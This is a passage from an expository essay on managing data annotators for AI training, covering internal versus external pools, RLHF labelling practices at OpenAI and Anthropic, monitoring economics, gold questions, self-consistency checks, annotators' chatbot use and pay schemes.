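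The reviewers were comparing their own pool's work with a rival's and may have favoured their own. Automated warnings, for example about too few corrections or too little variety in the passages, provide a partial check on this possible bias. The software had attached at least one warning to 74% of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, so most rejections had some basis besides taste. But 60% of the accepted conversations also had a warning, and reviewers often accepted these because they had been able to fix the problem.

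### Was contact the cause?

Contact was one of several differences between the pools. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years of annotation experience, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had three years or less. Six of the seven internal annotators were over 60, and most external annotators were much younger. The internal annotators also did the reviewing, which probably taught them what a good conversation looked like.

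Pay is a simple explanation for the short conversations. An external annotator earned the same fee for an acceptable four-turn conversation as for an eight-turn one, and the extra turns would have taken her over half an hour. An internal annotator earned an hourly wage, so she was paid for the time that extra turns took.

In the pilot, the internal annotators' conversations were slightly shorter than the external ones, so hourly pay alone did not lead to long conversations, assuming that IBM already paid each pool as it did later. The gap opened after the researchers asked for harder material. Most likely, annotators learned from feedback what the researchers wanted, and the internal pool lost no pay by providing it because they were paid by the hour. The study cannot separate the effects of feedback and pay, because the internal annotators had both better feedback and hourly pay. Rosenthal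 and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a controlled experiment and that paying per conversation encourages quantity.

Separate evidence suggests that some information never reached the external pool. In the survey, annotators had to put the steps of the task in order. All seven internal annotators answered correctly, but three of the ten external annotators who had written more than 100 conversations did not. Even a lazy annotator can know the official procedure, so these mistakes look more like the result of a correction that never reached them than of low effort. The researchers also noticed that many faults in the early external conversations were ones the internal annotators had already asked them about.

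The quality measures are also proxies. A corrected answer counts as a good sign because it suggests that the question was hard, but after the pilot the researchers had told everyone that they wanted more corrections and more varied passages. Annotators who wanted to please them could supply both without making the conversation a better test. This is a mild form of the multitask problem, and it may have affected the internal pool more because its members heard the message more often.

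### What the external pool was good for

The forty external annotators wrote about 5,000 conversations over the whole project, and the seven internal annotators wrote about 1,500. The external pool wrote more because it had more people, as its annotators averaged about 125 conversations each, compared with 214 for the internal annotators. Rosenthal and colleagues also say the external pool wrote more varied questions. Forty people probably think of more topics than seven, but the published figures measure only the variety of passages within a conversation, where the internal pool did better.

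They advise having the external pool write and the internal pool review and fix the work. They also suggest giving external annotators narrower tasks, such as writing an opening question that forces the chatbot to ask for clarification. Internal annotators can test the instructions first, so that their questions improve the guidance before it reaches external annotators, who cannot easily ask.

Having external annotators write conversations and internal annotators review them may save less time than it seems to. An internal annotator took 30 to 45 minutes on average to review a conversation. If a typical external conversation takes that long, she spends about as much time per turn repairing it as she would writing her own, though her own would also need a review. IBM's published benchmark uses only conversations that internal annotators both wrote and reviewed.

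### Annotation companies against Mechanical Turk

In *Quality Assured*, a much larger study, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of external pool. They hired four annotation companies and workers on the crowd platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to outline every surgical instrument in still frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The study involved 216 annotators and 34 checkers at the companies, 708 Mechanical Turk workers, and 57,648 annotated images.

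About 20% of the Mechanical Turk images were spam, which the researchers defined as deliberately poor work submitted to collect the payment, even though workers there needed more than 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate to take part. The companies produced no spam. They did more than twice as well on severe errors, meaning a missed instrument or an outline around something that was not an instrument. They charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk.

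Having a supervisor nearby seems to have mattered more than being close to the client, since the result was the opposite of what the number of intermediaries would predict. A Mechanical Turk worker deals with the requester through a single platform, whereas the company annotators worked for the researchers through both a software firm and an employer. But the company annotators worked in small teams in shared offices and knew that an experienced colleague would check their work.

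The comparison does not prove this, because the groups also differed in other ways. The Mechanical Turk workers used different software and annotated only four images each, while company annotators did 72 and had more chance to learn. The study also had no internal pool, so it cannot show how the companies would have compared with the researchers' own staff.

### Better instructions helped more than checking

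Rädsch and colleagues also tested two ways of improving the companies' work. One was the companies' own checking, in which someone reviewed each image and corrected its annotation where necessary. The other was better instructions. The shortest version had 168 words on seven slides, a longer one had 446 words, and the fullest had 961 words with pictures. Each annotator worked with only one version. The table gives the percentage of images with severe errors before and after checking.

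| | Short text | Longer text | Fullest text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 18 → 17 | 20 → 20 | 10 → 10 |
| Company 2 | 22 → 28 | 19 → 13 | 14 → 11 |
| Company 3 | 21 → 19 | 25 → 17 | 16 → 12 |
| Company 4 | 18 → 17 | 12 → 12 | 9 → 9 |

With the short instructions, checking had no effect on average, and at one company it made the labelling worse. Replacing the short instructions with the fullest version, which included pictures, cut severe errors from about 20% to 12% before anyone checked the work. The longer text without pictures helped much less, and at two companies the error rate rose slightly. The researchers also scored how closely each outline matched the correct one. With the two longer versions, checking left the median score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the others.

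These results suggest that missing information was the main cause of the errors. The same companies did the work under the same checks, and only the instructions were meant to change. An annotator who wanted to do as little as possible would have had no reason to work harder after getting more slides. The researchers also declined to answer questions about the instructions, so annotators could not get the information any other way.

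The short version of the slides defines a medical instrument as a long rigid object placed inside the patient and controlled from outside, and gives examples such as a scalpel. Only the longer versions list things that do not count, including needles, bandages and metal clips. A conscientious annotator with the short version might well outline a needle, which would be a severe error, and a conscientious checker with the same slides would leave it there. This would explain why checking worked better at Companies 2 and 3 once the checkers had fuller instructions.

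Two other factors may explain part of the improvement. The companies received the versions in order of length, at least ten days apart, so their checkers and managers may have learned from earlier rounds. Annotators may also have taken a detailed guide with pictures as a sign that the client would look closely at the results.

Effort still mattered. The spam on Mechanical Turk plainly came from a lack of effort, and better slides would not have stopped people who had no intention of reading them. Checking also helped somewhat on difficult images, such as those with overlapping instruments or poor light.

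### Students and crowdworkers in 2026

A more recent comparison shows that a misunderstanding can easily look like a difference between groups. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had students and paid crowdworkers label 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators recorded which topics a sentence covered, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that referred to each topic.

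On the easier task, the crowdworkers agreed with one another more than the students did, scoring 79 against 63 on a scale where 100 means identical labels. The students' score was low largely because two of them had misread the guidelines and marked a topic as neutral, instead of leaving it blank, when a sentence did not mention it. The crowdworkers benefited from this mistake, because the researchers then added a warning about it to the crowdworkers' screen. On the harder task, the students agreed more, scoring 51 against 32. The crowdworkers often marked far too many words or split a phrase into separate pieces.

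Donhauser and colleagues also trained models on each set of labels, and on a set that an expert had revised. On the easier task, the source of the labels made little difference. The best model trained on crowdworkers' labels scored 86.0, and the best trained on the expert's scored 86.4. On the harder task, the scores were 65.5 and 71.5. The students received course credit and took several weeks, while the crowdworkers earned money and finished each study within two days, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance either. It does suggest that who does the labelling matters less when the task leaves little room for misunderstanding.

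### How OpenAI moved closer to its annotators

AI developers have sometimes changed how closely they work with external annotators, as OpenAI did in its early research on summaries. In the project behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI managed quality control. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, annotators agreed with an OpenAI researcher 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time.

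The trained model learned to copy whole sentences from the original post, and the annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. OpenAI's researchers suspected that annotators were mainly checking whether a summary copied the text, which is quick to do. The annotators may have been following the instructions rather than shirking, because the instructions warned against including information that was not in the post and did not mention copying. They also agreed with each other 46% of the time, more often than they agreed with the researchers. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the annotators probably shared a rule, either a shortcut or an honest reading of the instructions.

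OpenAI used a different approach for its next summarisation project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first did many comparisons themselves to understand the task. They then recruited annotators through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. New annotators went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. They could ask questions in a chat room and during office hours, and researchers occasionally called them to discuss disagreements. OpenAI kept only those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, and later dismissed the weakest.

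In the 2020 project, annotators chose between two summaries, so random choice would give 50% agreement. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across all the training data, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. To compare the two projects, agreement can be adjusted for chance, so that 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement between annotators and researchers was then about 17 in 2019 and about 54 on the 2020 set. Agreement among researchers was about 48 in 2019 and about 46 on the 2020 set.

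Closer contact may not be the only cause of this improvement, because OpenAI also changed its training, its selection of annotators and its way of collecting data. Choosing people because they agree with the researchers raises agreement even if nobody tries harder. There is some evidence that talking helps, since the researchers' own agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons with each other, even though they presumably had not been shirking before.

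### Anthropic's lighter approach

Anthropic managed its annotators much less closely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Mechanical Turk workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They focused on the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged them by how varied and sophisticated their side of the conversation was, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. The selected workers could join a Slack channel, which Anthropic used mainly to hear about problems and make sure the pay was fair.

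Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreeing with them. When they later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 examples, average agreement was about 63%, which they call poor. They also hired people on Upwork and found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations there because they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster.

The difference between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 77% does not show that OpenAI's annotators tried harder. OpenAI trained its annotators to share the researchers' judgement of short summaries, whereas Anthropic wanted a range of opinions about open-ended conversations. Agreement also depends on how difficult the examples are. In OpenAI's data, it ranged from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and weakest annotators to 85% for the easiest comparisons and best annotators. Anthropic's researchers suspected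 that their 320 examples were unrepresentative, and with a sample of that size, chance alone could move the result by about five percentage points either way.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's later InstructGPT project, reports rates of about 73% and 77% for two groups of contractors. These are also hard to compare with the others because they measure how often annotators agreed with one another, and two annotators who misread the instructions in the same way can agree perfectly.

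### What developers have disclosed since

Later papers describe similar ways to combine contact with annotators and checks on their work. For OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second annotator often gave detailed comments on the first one's work, and the first could reply. The team also talked frequently with annotators on Slack.

*MENLO* (2025) evaluated how natural AI replies sound in 47 languages, using both expert and vendor annotators. The experts had two or three live question sessions a week, and the vendor annotators had one. The team compared the vendor's labels with the experts' to find systematic misunderstandings. Because the pools also differed in expertise, any gap between their labels would not isolate the effect of the extra sessions.

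The vendor annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) faced more checks. They completed ten training tasks, took attention tests, and explained their choice in writing for 28% of the comparisons in the main phase. Internal auditors helped grade explanations from the training phase. The project removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks, but it mainly responded to poor work by giving more guidance.

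### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of distance would recruit all the annotators from one source, pay them all by the hour, and give them the same task and starting instructions. The only difference, assigned at random, would be whether they could talk to the researchers. Random assignment is practical in this kind of research. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 165 crowdworkers to different text-labelling tasks, one of which used revised instructions.

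Two groups would be enough to measure the overall effect of contact. One could message the researchers directly, and the other would send questions through an intermediary, as IBM's external pool did. A third group would help explain the result. Its members could not contact anyone, but would promptly receive a written copy of every answer the researchers gave to the first group. If they did as well as the first group, the benefit of contact would come from the information. If they did worse, personal contact probably makes people more willing to make an effort, or helps them in ways that a written answer cannot.

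Every conversation should have the same number of turns, so that length does not distort the results. Reviewers from outside all the groups should judge the work without knowing who wrote it. The researchers should also measure something annotators do not expect them to count, such as who notices a contradiction planted deep in one of the passages. This would measure care more directly than counting corrections would.

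The test would need more people than IBM's internal pool had. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as IBM's, where reviewers accepted 87% of one pool's conversations and 69% of the other's. They would need about 80 conversations from each group if every conversation were independent, but conversations by the same person tend to be similar. If each annotator writes 20, and a fifth of the variation in quality is between people, the standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. Each group would therefore need about 380 conversations from 19 annotators. The researchers could then repeat the test with a fee per accepted conversation to see whether contact matters more when annotators have a financial reason to hurry.

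## Deciding how much work to check, and how

The requester will want to check some of the labels, whether the annotators are internal or external. Checking every item carefully would mean doing the job twice, so the requester has to decide how many to check and how. The right number depends on the purpose. A few checks may be enough to discourage careless work, but proving that a particular annotator skims one item in five can take thousands.

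### When skimming does not pay

An annotator gains nothing by skimming if her chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss if she is caught, exceeds the value of the effort she saves. Suppose that reading a pair of long answers takes three minutes and she values her time at $20 an hour, so choosing at random saves her $1. If the requester checks one item in 20, and half of random choices are right, her chance of getting caught on any one item is 2.5%. To deter her, the loss must exceed $40, far more than she would lose if the requester refused to pay for the bad label.

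The threat of dismissal might be enough. If she earns $5 an hour more than she could elsewhere, and expects to work 20 hours a week for another ten weeks, losing the job would cost her $1,000. The requester could then deter her by checking slightly more than one item in 500. A contractor who can return the next day under a new name, as some spammers did after Scale AI banned them, might lose only $10. To deter him, the requester would have to check more than one item in five. Distance can therefore make monitoring more expensive even if the two workers are equally conscientious.

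Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz based a theory of unemployment on this condition in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). In their model, an employer catches shirking workers at a rate *q* and dismisses them. A worker makes an effort if *q*(*V*ₑ − *V*ᵤ) ≥ *e*, where *V*ₑ is the value to her of having the job, *V*ᵤ is the value of being unemployed, and *e* is the burden of the effort. If she could immediately get an identical job, the two values would be equal and the threat of dismissal would not deter her from shirking. Each firm therefore pays more than workers would otherwise accept. Because every firm does this, there are fewer jobs than people who want them, and a dismissed worker spends some time unemployed.

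The extra pay also has to be higher if the job will probably end soon anyway. Ignoring interest, it equals *be*/*q*, where *b* is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons. Suppose careful work costs an annotator $100 of effort a week, and a skimmer would last an average of four weeks before being noticed. On projects that last two weeks on average, the requester would have to pay an extra $200 a week for the threat of dismissal to deter skimming. In a job that lasts two years, about $4 a week would be enough. A vendor can reduce this cost by moving good annotators from one project to the next, because they would then lose more future work if they were dismissed.

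Stronger incentives also justify better checks. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call this the monitoring intensity principle in their textbook *Economics, Organization and Management* (1992). If the incentive strength is again *α*, and the measure has random error with variance *V*, a worker who dislikes risk needs about ½*rα*²*V* in extra pay to accept the uncertainty, where *r* is the strength of her dislike. Doubling *α* quadruples this amount, so a given reduction in *V* saves four times as much. Better measurement also makes strong incentives cheaper to use. Liu and colleagues likewise find that monitoring and pay complement each other in their model of annotation. A large bonus for accuracy therefore works poorly with a minimal audit, and an extensive audit is mostly wasted if its results don't affect anyone's pay or prospects.

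### What call-centre staff did when checks fell

The deterrence condition assumes that people shirk whenever they would gain from it. Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor tested this assumption for *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002) with a field experiment at a company whose call-centre staff asked people for donations. Employees earned more for obtaining more pledges, so they had a reason to record pledges nobody had made. The company discouraged this by telephoning a sample of the supposed donors.

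For the experiment, the company varied how many of the false pledges it reported back to the call centres, so that checks seemed more frequent at some times than at others. It also made extra calls without telling staff the results, which allowed the researchers to measure cheating even when the company seemed to be checking very little. Neither the employees nor their local managers knew about the experiment.

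A significant share of employees cheated more when checks seemed to fall, as the deterrence condition predicts, but a substantial share did not respond at all. Employees who thought the company treated its staff unfairly or did not care about them were more likely to take advantage of the change. The researchers found no sign that people who could easily find a comparable job responded more strongly, although Shapiro and Stiglitz's model implies that they should, because they had less to lose.

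As in labelling, workers could earn money by submitting results they had not produced, and the company could verify only a sample. The results suggest that some annotators would remain careful with few checks, and that when a requester checks less, cheating may rise most among people who already feel badly treated. The second inference is less secure because the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, and people inclined to cheat may also be inclined to call their employer unfair. The participants were also employees with managers nearby, so the experiment does not measure how many contractors in an external pool would cheat when checks are few.

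These findings complicate the common suggestion, made in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), that a project can inspect a smaller share of items once its procedures have settled. This makes sense if the early errors came from unclear instructions. If some annotators were also working honestly because they were being checked, the requester should reduce the checks without announcing it, and keep checking a few items at random so that errors do not rise unnoticed.

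### How much a single check can tell

A failed check is weak evidence of carelessness when careful people also disagree. Liu and colleagues represent an annotator's attention by *η*, the probability that she attends to an item and labels it according to her real judgement rather than by flipping a coin. If the requester compares her label with a second label for the same item, the two agree with probability (1 + *cη*)/2, where *c* measures how informative the check is.

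When the second label comes from an expert, *c* depends on how clear the items are. If 90% of attentive annotators would choose the first answer in a comparison, and the expert has the same 90% chance of choosing it, *c* is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64. If both figures are only 60%, *c* falls to 0.04. A fully attentive annotator would then agree with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. For a whole set of checks, *c* is the average over its items.

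The table uses two values of *c* and allows 5% of fully attentive annotators to fail the test and 5% of the less attentive ones to pass.

| | Weak check (*c* = 0.3) | Informative check (*c* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if she attends to every item | 65% | 95% |
| Agreement if she attends to 80% of items | 62% | 86% |
| Agreement if she attends to none | 50% | 50% |
| Checks needed to tell 80% from full attention | about 2,800 | about 107 |
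| Checks needed to tell no attention from full attention | about 115 | about 10 |

Even a weak check can identify someone who clicks at random throughout. Occasional skimming is much harder to prove, because an annotator who skips a fifth of her reading lowers her agreement rate by only three percentage points under the weak check. The number of checks needed grows roughly with 1/*c*², so tripling *c*, the informativeness of each check, cuts the number needed to about one-ninth or less. Choosing clearer items to check may therefore help more than hiring more auditors.

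A requester can also reduce the work by checking items one at a time and stopping once the evidence is clear enough. With the standard procedure, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, the informative check would need about 45 to 60 items on average instead of 107.

Deterrence requires less proof than this, but a weak check still requires a large penalty. Suppose that an annotator saves $40 of effort a week by skimming a fifth of the items. The requester checks 50 items and sets the pass mark so that about 4% of fully attentive annotators fail. With the informative check, the skimmer fails about 72% of the time. That is about 68 percentage points more than if she were attentive, so a penalty of about $60 is enough to deter her. With the weak check, she fails only about 10% of the time, and the penalty would have to be around $700. About one in 25 attentive annotators would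 also incur that penalty by chance.

### Expert audits and self-consistency checks

The obvious way to check labels is to have an expert judge a sample. Liu and colleagues estimated how large the sample needed to be for four real sets of comparisons. Three sets needed between 100 and 500 audited items per annotator to reduce the combined risk of the two kinds of error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer, because one answer was usually clearly better.

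These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test uses the data as well as possible and that the share of people who would prefer each answer is known. An annotator might label 1,000 items a week, and a company that assessed everyone weekly would have to audit a few hundred of each person's items. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to do this could have them label the data instead, and would then need a way to assess the experts. They may overstate the difficulty somewhat, because a company can combine several weeks of results and look more closely at people whose early scores are poor.

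Auditing a dataset as a whole takes far fewer checks than auditing each annotator. If 40 annotators produced the data, 500 random checks give a fairly good estimate of the overall error rate but cover only about 12 items per annotator. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation, and found that samples were often too small to estimate even the overall error rate soundly. An auditor who finds five errors in 100 items can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%.

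To assess individuals more cheaply, Liu and colleagues propose giving an annotator some items twice and checking whether her labels match. This self-consistency check needs no expert, and it does not penalise her for unusual preferences, because it compares her labels only with her own. If an attentive annotator gives the same label 95% of the time, *c* is 0.9 even when the public would be evenly divided over the items. The 107 checks in the table would add about 11% to the cost of labelling 1,000 items. In their calculations, self-consistency checks outperformed expert audits over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on a dataset where most comparisons were close.

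The weak point is the assumption that careless labels match only half the time. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will give the same label twice on every item, and will score higher than a careful person who occasionally changes her mind. If the requester swaps the positions of the two answers the second time, she can catch an annotator who always clicks on the left, but not one who chooses by length.

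An expert audit may also struggle to expose such a rule. If the expert prefers the longer answer 60% of the time, an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading will agree with the expert on 60% of items. Under the weak check, a fully attentive annotator agrees on only 65%. To detect the rule, the requester would do better to include pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

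Annotators do use rules of this kind. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nine of whom had also managed them. Three mentioned annotators who relied on shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from keywords instead of reading it carefully. The interviewees usually thought mistakes were honest, and four blamed fatigue.

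Self-consistency checks are rare in published research. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and others, who found that just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language research reported one. One interviewee, asked about the idea, said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Another called it "low-hanging fruit" for assessing annotators. Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait before repeating an item. The annotator may remember her first answer if the gap is too short, but over a longer one she may come to understand the task better and have good reason to change her answer.

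### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that the requester mixes in with the ordinary ones. It can expose random clicking, and it can also expose a consistent shortcut if the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two rules for choosing these items. The answer should be nearly certain, because a wrong answer to a debatable question is weak evidence of inattention. The item should also look like all the others, because an annotator who can recognise gold questions can work carefully only on those.

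One method for choosing gold questions uses a reward model to find the items on which the model is most confident. Human experts can then remove unsuitable ones. On most of the six comparison datasets tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of items. But items with very clear answers are probably easier than average, so someone who reads quickly may pass the gold questions and still miss the subtle differences that matter in other items. If the reward model is biased towards long answers, the items it selects may also favour annotators who share that bias.

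The team tested the second rule in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs of chatbot replies and chose the safer reply in each pair. Two pairs were gold questions. These looked like ordinary items to 45 annotators, while the other 45 saw them with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and stated which reply to select. The team told everyone to expect a check and paid a bonus worth half the basic pay to those who answered both gold questions correctly.

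The researchers then looked at accuracy on the seven ordinary items, which also had fairly clear answers. Among annotators given disguised gold questions, those who passed averaged 92.2% and those who failed averaged 81.1%. With obvious gold questions, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was 11 percentage points with disguised questions, compared with 7 with obvious ones.

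Chance could easily produce that four-point difference, since with 45 people in each group and seven ordinary items per person, random variation would typically move it by five points or more. At least one of the obvious questions was also flawed, because its added sentence asked for the more harmful reply, and an annotator who followed the main instruction to choose the safer one would have failed. The results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. They also concern how well gold questions identify careful annotators, not whether disguising the questions made anyone more careful.

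Gold questions may not stay disguised, because the requester reuses a limited set of them. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes how a group of workers could pool the items they had seen and work out which were probably gold.

Annotators can easily identify gold questions in some projects by comparing their lists. In a hypothetical project, 1,000 annotators each label 100 ordinary items and ten gold questions drawn from a set of 50. Three people label each ordinary item. Two annotators who compare lists can expect to share two gold questions but only 0.2 ordinary items, so an item on both lists is gold about nine times in ten. If the set had 1,000 gold questions, a shared item would be gold about one time in three. A requester can also make the comparison less useful by giving more of the ordinary items to many people, although this means paying for extra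 labels.

An annotator who knows the pass mark can aim for it. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that as the number of gold questions grows, a calculating annotator will reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. More gold questions measure her attention more accurately, but the requester still has to set the pass mark at the level of care it wants.

Requesters can use gold questions before the main work begins as well as during it. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend that annotators pass a set of them before starting, in contrast to the common practice of checking quality only after all the data has arrived. Late checks can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a project that had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers after paying all of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable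 labels from $40.98 to $93.33. However, an entry test mainly shows whether annotators can do the task, and they may still read less carefully as the work goes on.

### Why teams rely on agreement

The most common measure of quality is agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed, seven had calculated agreement, eight had looked through some of the labels to see whether they seemed right, and only four had compared them with gold labels. Agreement is easy to calculate and does not require anyone to know the right answer.

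Several interviewees doubted that agreement measured what they cared about. Four said that high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct, but teams often felt they had to achieve it for outsiders to accept the data. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers should really be doing.

A team can also damage its data by trying to increase agreement. One interviewee worked on a project that looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where speakers constantly interrupt one another. Researchers found it hard to decide whether an exchange contained one reference or several, so the team began to label longer stretches of text. This made agreement easier to reach, but a claim about a woman that lawyers repeated three times now counted only once. The interviewee thought the repetition mattered because it makes a claim affect listeners more.

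Raw agreement between annotators can be a misleading measure of effort. Suppose that 95% of the messages in a dataset are harmless, and two annotators ignore the text and each mark a random 95% as harmless. They will agree about 90% of the time. Their score on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that adjusts for chance agreement, will be zero. But kappa does not correct for shared shortcuts, so two annotators who compare answers by always choosing the longer one will get a perfect score.

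Low agreement is no easier to interpret. Harvey and colleagues say it can result from annotators not following the instructions, unclear instructions, items with too little information, or differences in people's values. Only the first is the annotator's fault. The paper cites Zhang and others (2025), who found that managers often treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were unclear, this punishes annotators for the requester's mistake, and their replacements will disagree just as much.

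Self-consistency checks can help distinguish these cases. If two annotators disagree with each other but each gives the same labels a week later, they probably have different opinions or read the instructions differently. If both change many of their own labels, carelessness or unclear items are more likely explanations. The requester can then look at a few of the disputed items, which is usually cheaper than dismissing people and starting again.

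### Annotators who use language models

All of these checks compare one label with another, so they work less well when an annotator submits a chatbot's answer, which may be good. This still matters to a requester who is paying for human judgement and could have bought the chatbot's answers for far less. Harvey and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of problem, in which the label is unsuitable because of who or what produced it.

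Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because they measure different things. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that came from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which may mean less experienced researchers missed some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to complete parts of the survey itself, which had not asked them to avoid it.

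Workers' reported use of language models approaches one-third in crowd tasks that involve a lot of text, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes one laboratory where up to 45% of submissions showed clear signs of a language model. One participant wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." The same paper cites a study by Veselovsky and others in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a model after being asked not to.

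Fully automated participants seem to be much less common. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated responses among 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. Most of these responses looked more like the work of older bots than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effects of either automation or people using AI for help. Platforms with their own panels of participants charged more, but they cost the least per answer of acceptable quality.

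The lead author works for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so has an interest in such comparisons. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a test, Prolific's detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is a strong result for fully automated responses, but it doesn't show that the detector would catch a person who reads a chatbot's answer in another window and types it in.

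Most of this evidence concerns surveys and written answers. Choosing between two replies involves no writing, so annotators may have less reason to ask a model. But reading two long replies takes minutes, so annotators who are paid a fixed amount per comparison have an incentive to copy them into a chatbot instead, which takes seconds. None of these figures measures how often they do this.

If annotators use a chatbot to answer, gold questions will probably be the first check to fail, because a good one has a clear answer that a capable model is likely to get right. Items selected with a reward model are especially vulnerable because they were already easy for another model. Self-consistency checks fail if the chatbot usually gives the same answer twice. Agreement between annotators may rise, because those who consult similar models will make similar choices. An expert audit will still detect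 the chatbot's mistakes, but it will find nothing unusual if the chatbot is right as often as a careful person.

Requesters therefore look for evidence of how annotators worked. Eckman and colleagues recommend recording how long each item takes and how often people revise their answers. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign, and 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style. Fast completion is useful evidence of low effort, whatever the cause, but an annotator can hide it by waiting before submitting. Writing style can't be checked when the annotator only clicks on one of two replies.

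Preventive measures have similar limits. Of the 44 researchers, 31 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of these had warned workers against using AI, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. Some researchers show the text as an image, which makes it harder to transfer but does not stop someone from photographing the screen. Only five of the 44 had used software to detect AI-written text, and Velutharambath and colleagues warn that no such tool is universally reliable. A requester who rejects work because the software flagged it will sometimes refuse to pay an honest person, and annotators who expect unfair treatment may be less willing to take care.

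Direct supervision is harder to evade. The 2026 review considers settings that supervise participants or verify their identities to be at lower risk. Some researchers have used experts or members of their own team instead of crowdworkers. An employee can use a chatbot too, but colleagues may notice. None of these studies compares internal and external pools directly, so the size of the internal pool's advantage is unknown.

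## Setting the pay

Besides deciding how much to check, the requester has to decide what to pay for and how much of the pay should depend on measured quality. These choices determine who loses money when a reviewer makes a mistake.

### What each form of pay rewards

Most annotators earn an hourly wage, a fee for each item, or a fee for each item the requester accepts. A requester can add a quality bonus to any of these.

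| Form of pay | How an annotator can earn more | What she loses if a reviewer wrongly rejects an item |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Work longer | Nothing at once, though her record may suffer |
| Per item | Work faster | Nothing at once, though her record may suffer |
| Per accepted item | Get more items past the reviewer each hour | The fee |
| Basic pay plus a quality bonus | Meet the standard for the bonus | Some or all of the bonus |

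With hourly pay, the requester bears the cost of slow work, careless work and its own reviewers' mistakes. Paying per accepted item shifts these costs to the annotator, but it can still reward haste, even though only work that passes review is paid. In an invented example, the fee is $5 per accepted item. A careful item takes 15 minutes and passes review 90% of the time, while a hasty one takes 10 minutes and passes 75% of the time. The careful annotator earns $18 an hour on average and the hasty one earns $22.50. The hasty annotator would earn less than the careful one only if reviewers rejected more than 40% of hasty items.

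Wrong rejections cost the careful annotator $2 an hour in this example. The requester saves that money, so it has little financial reason to review more accurately. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, which can disqualify her from later tasks.

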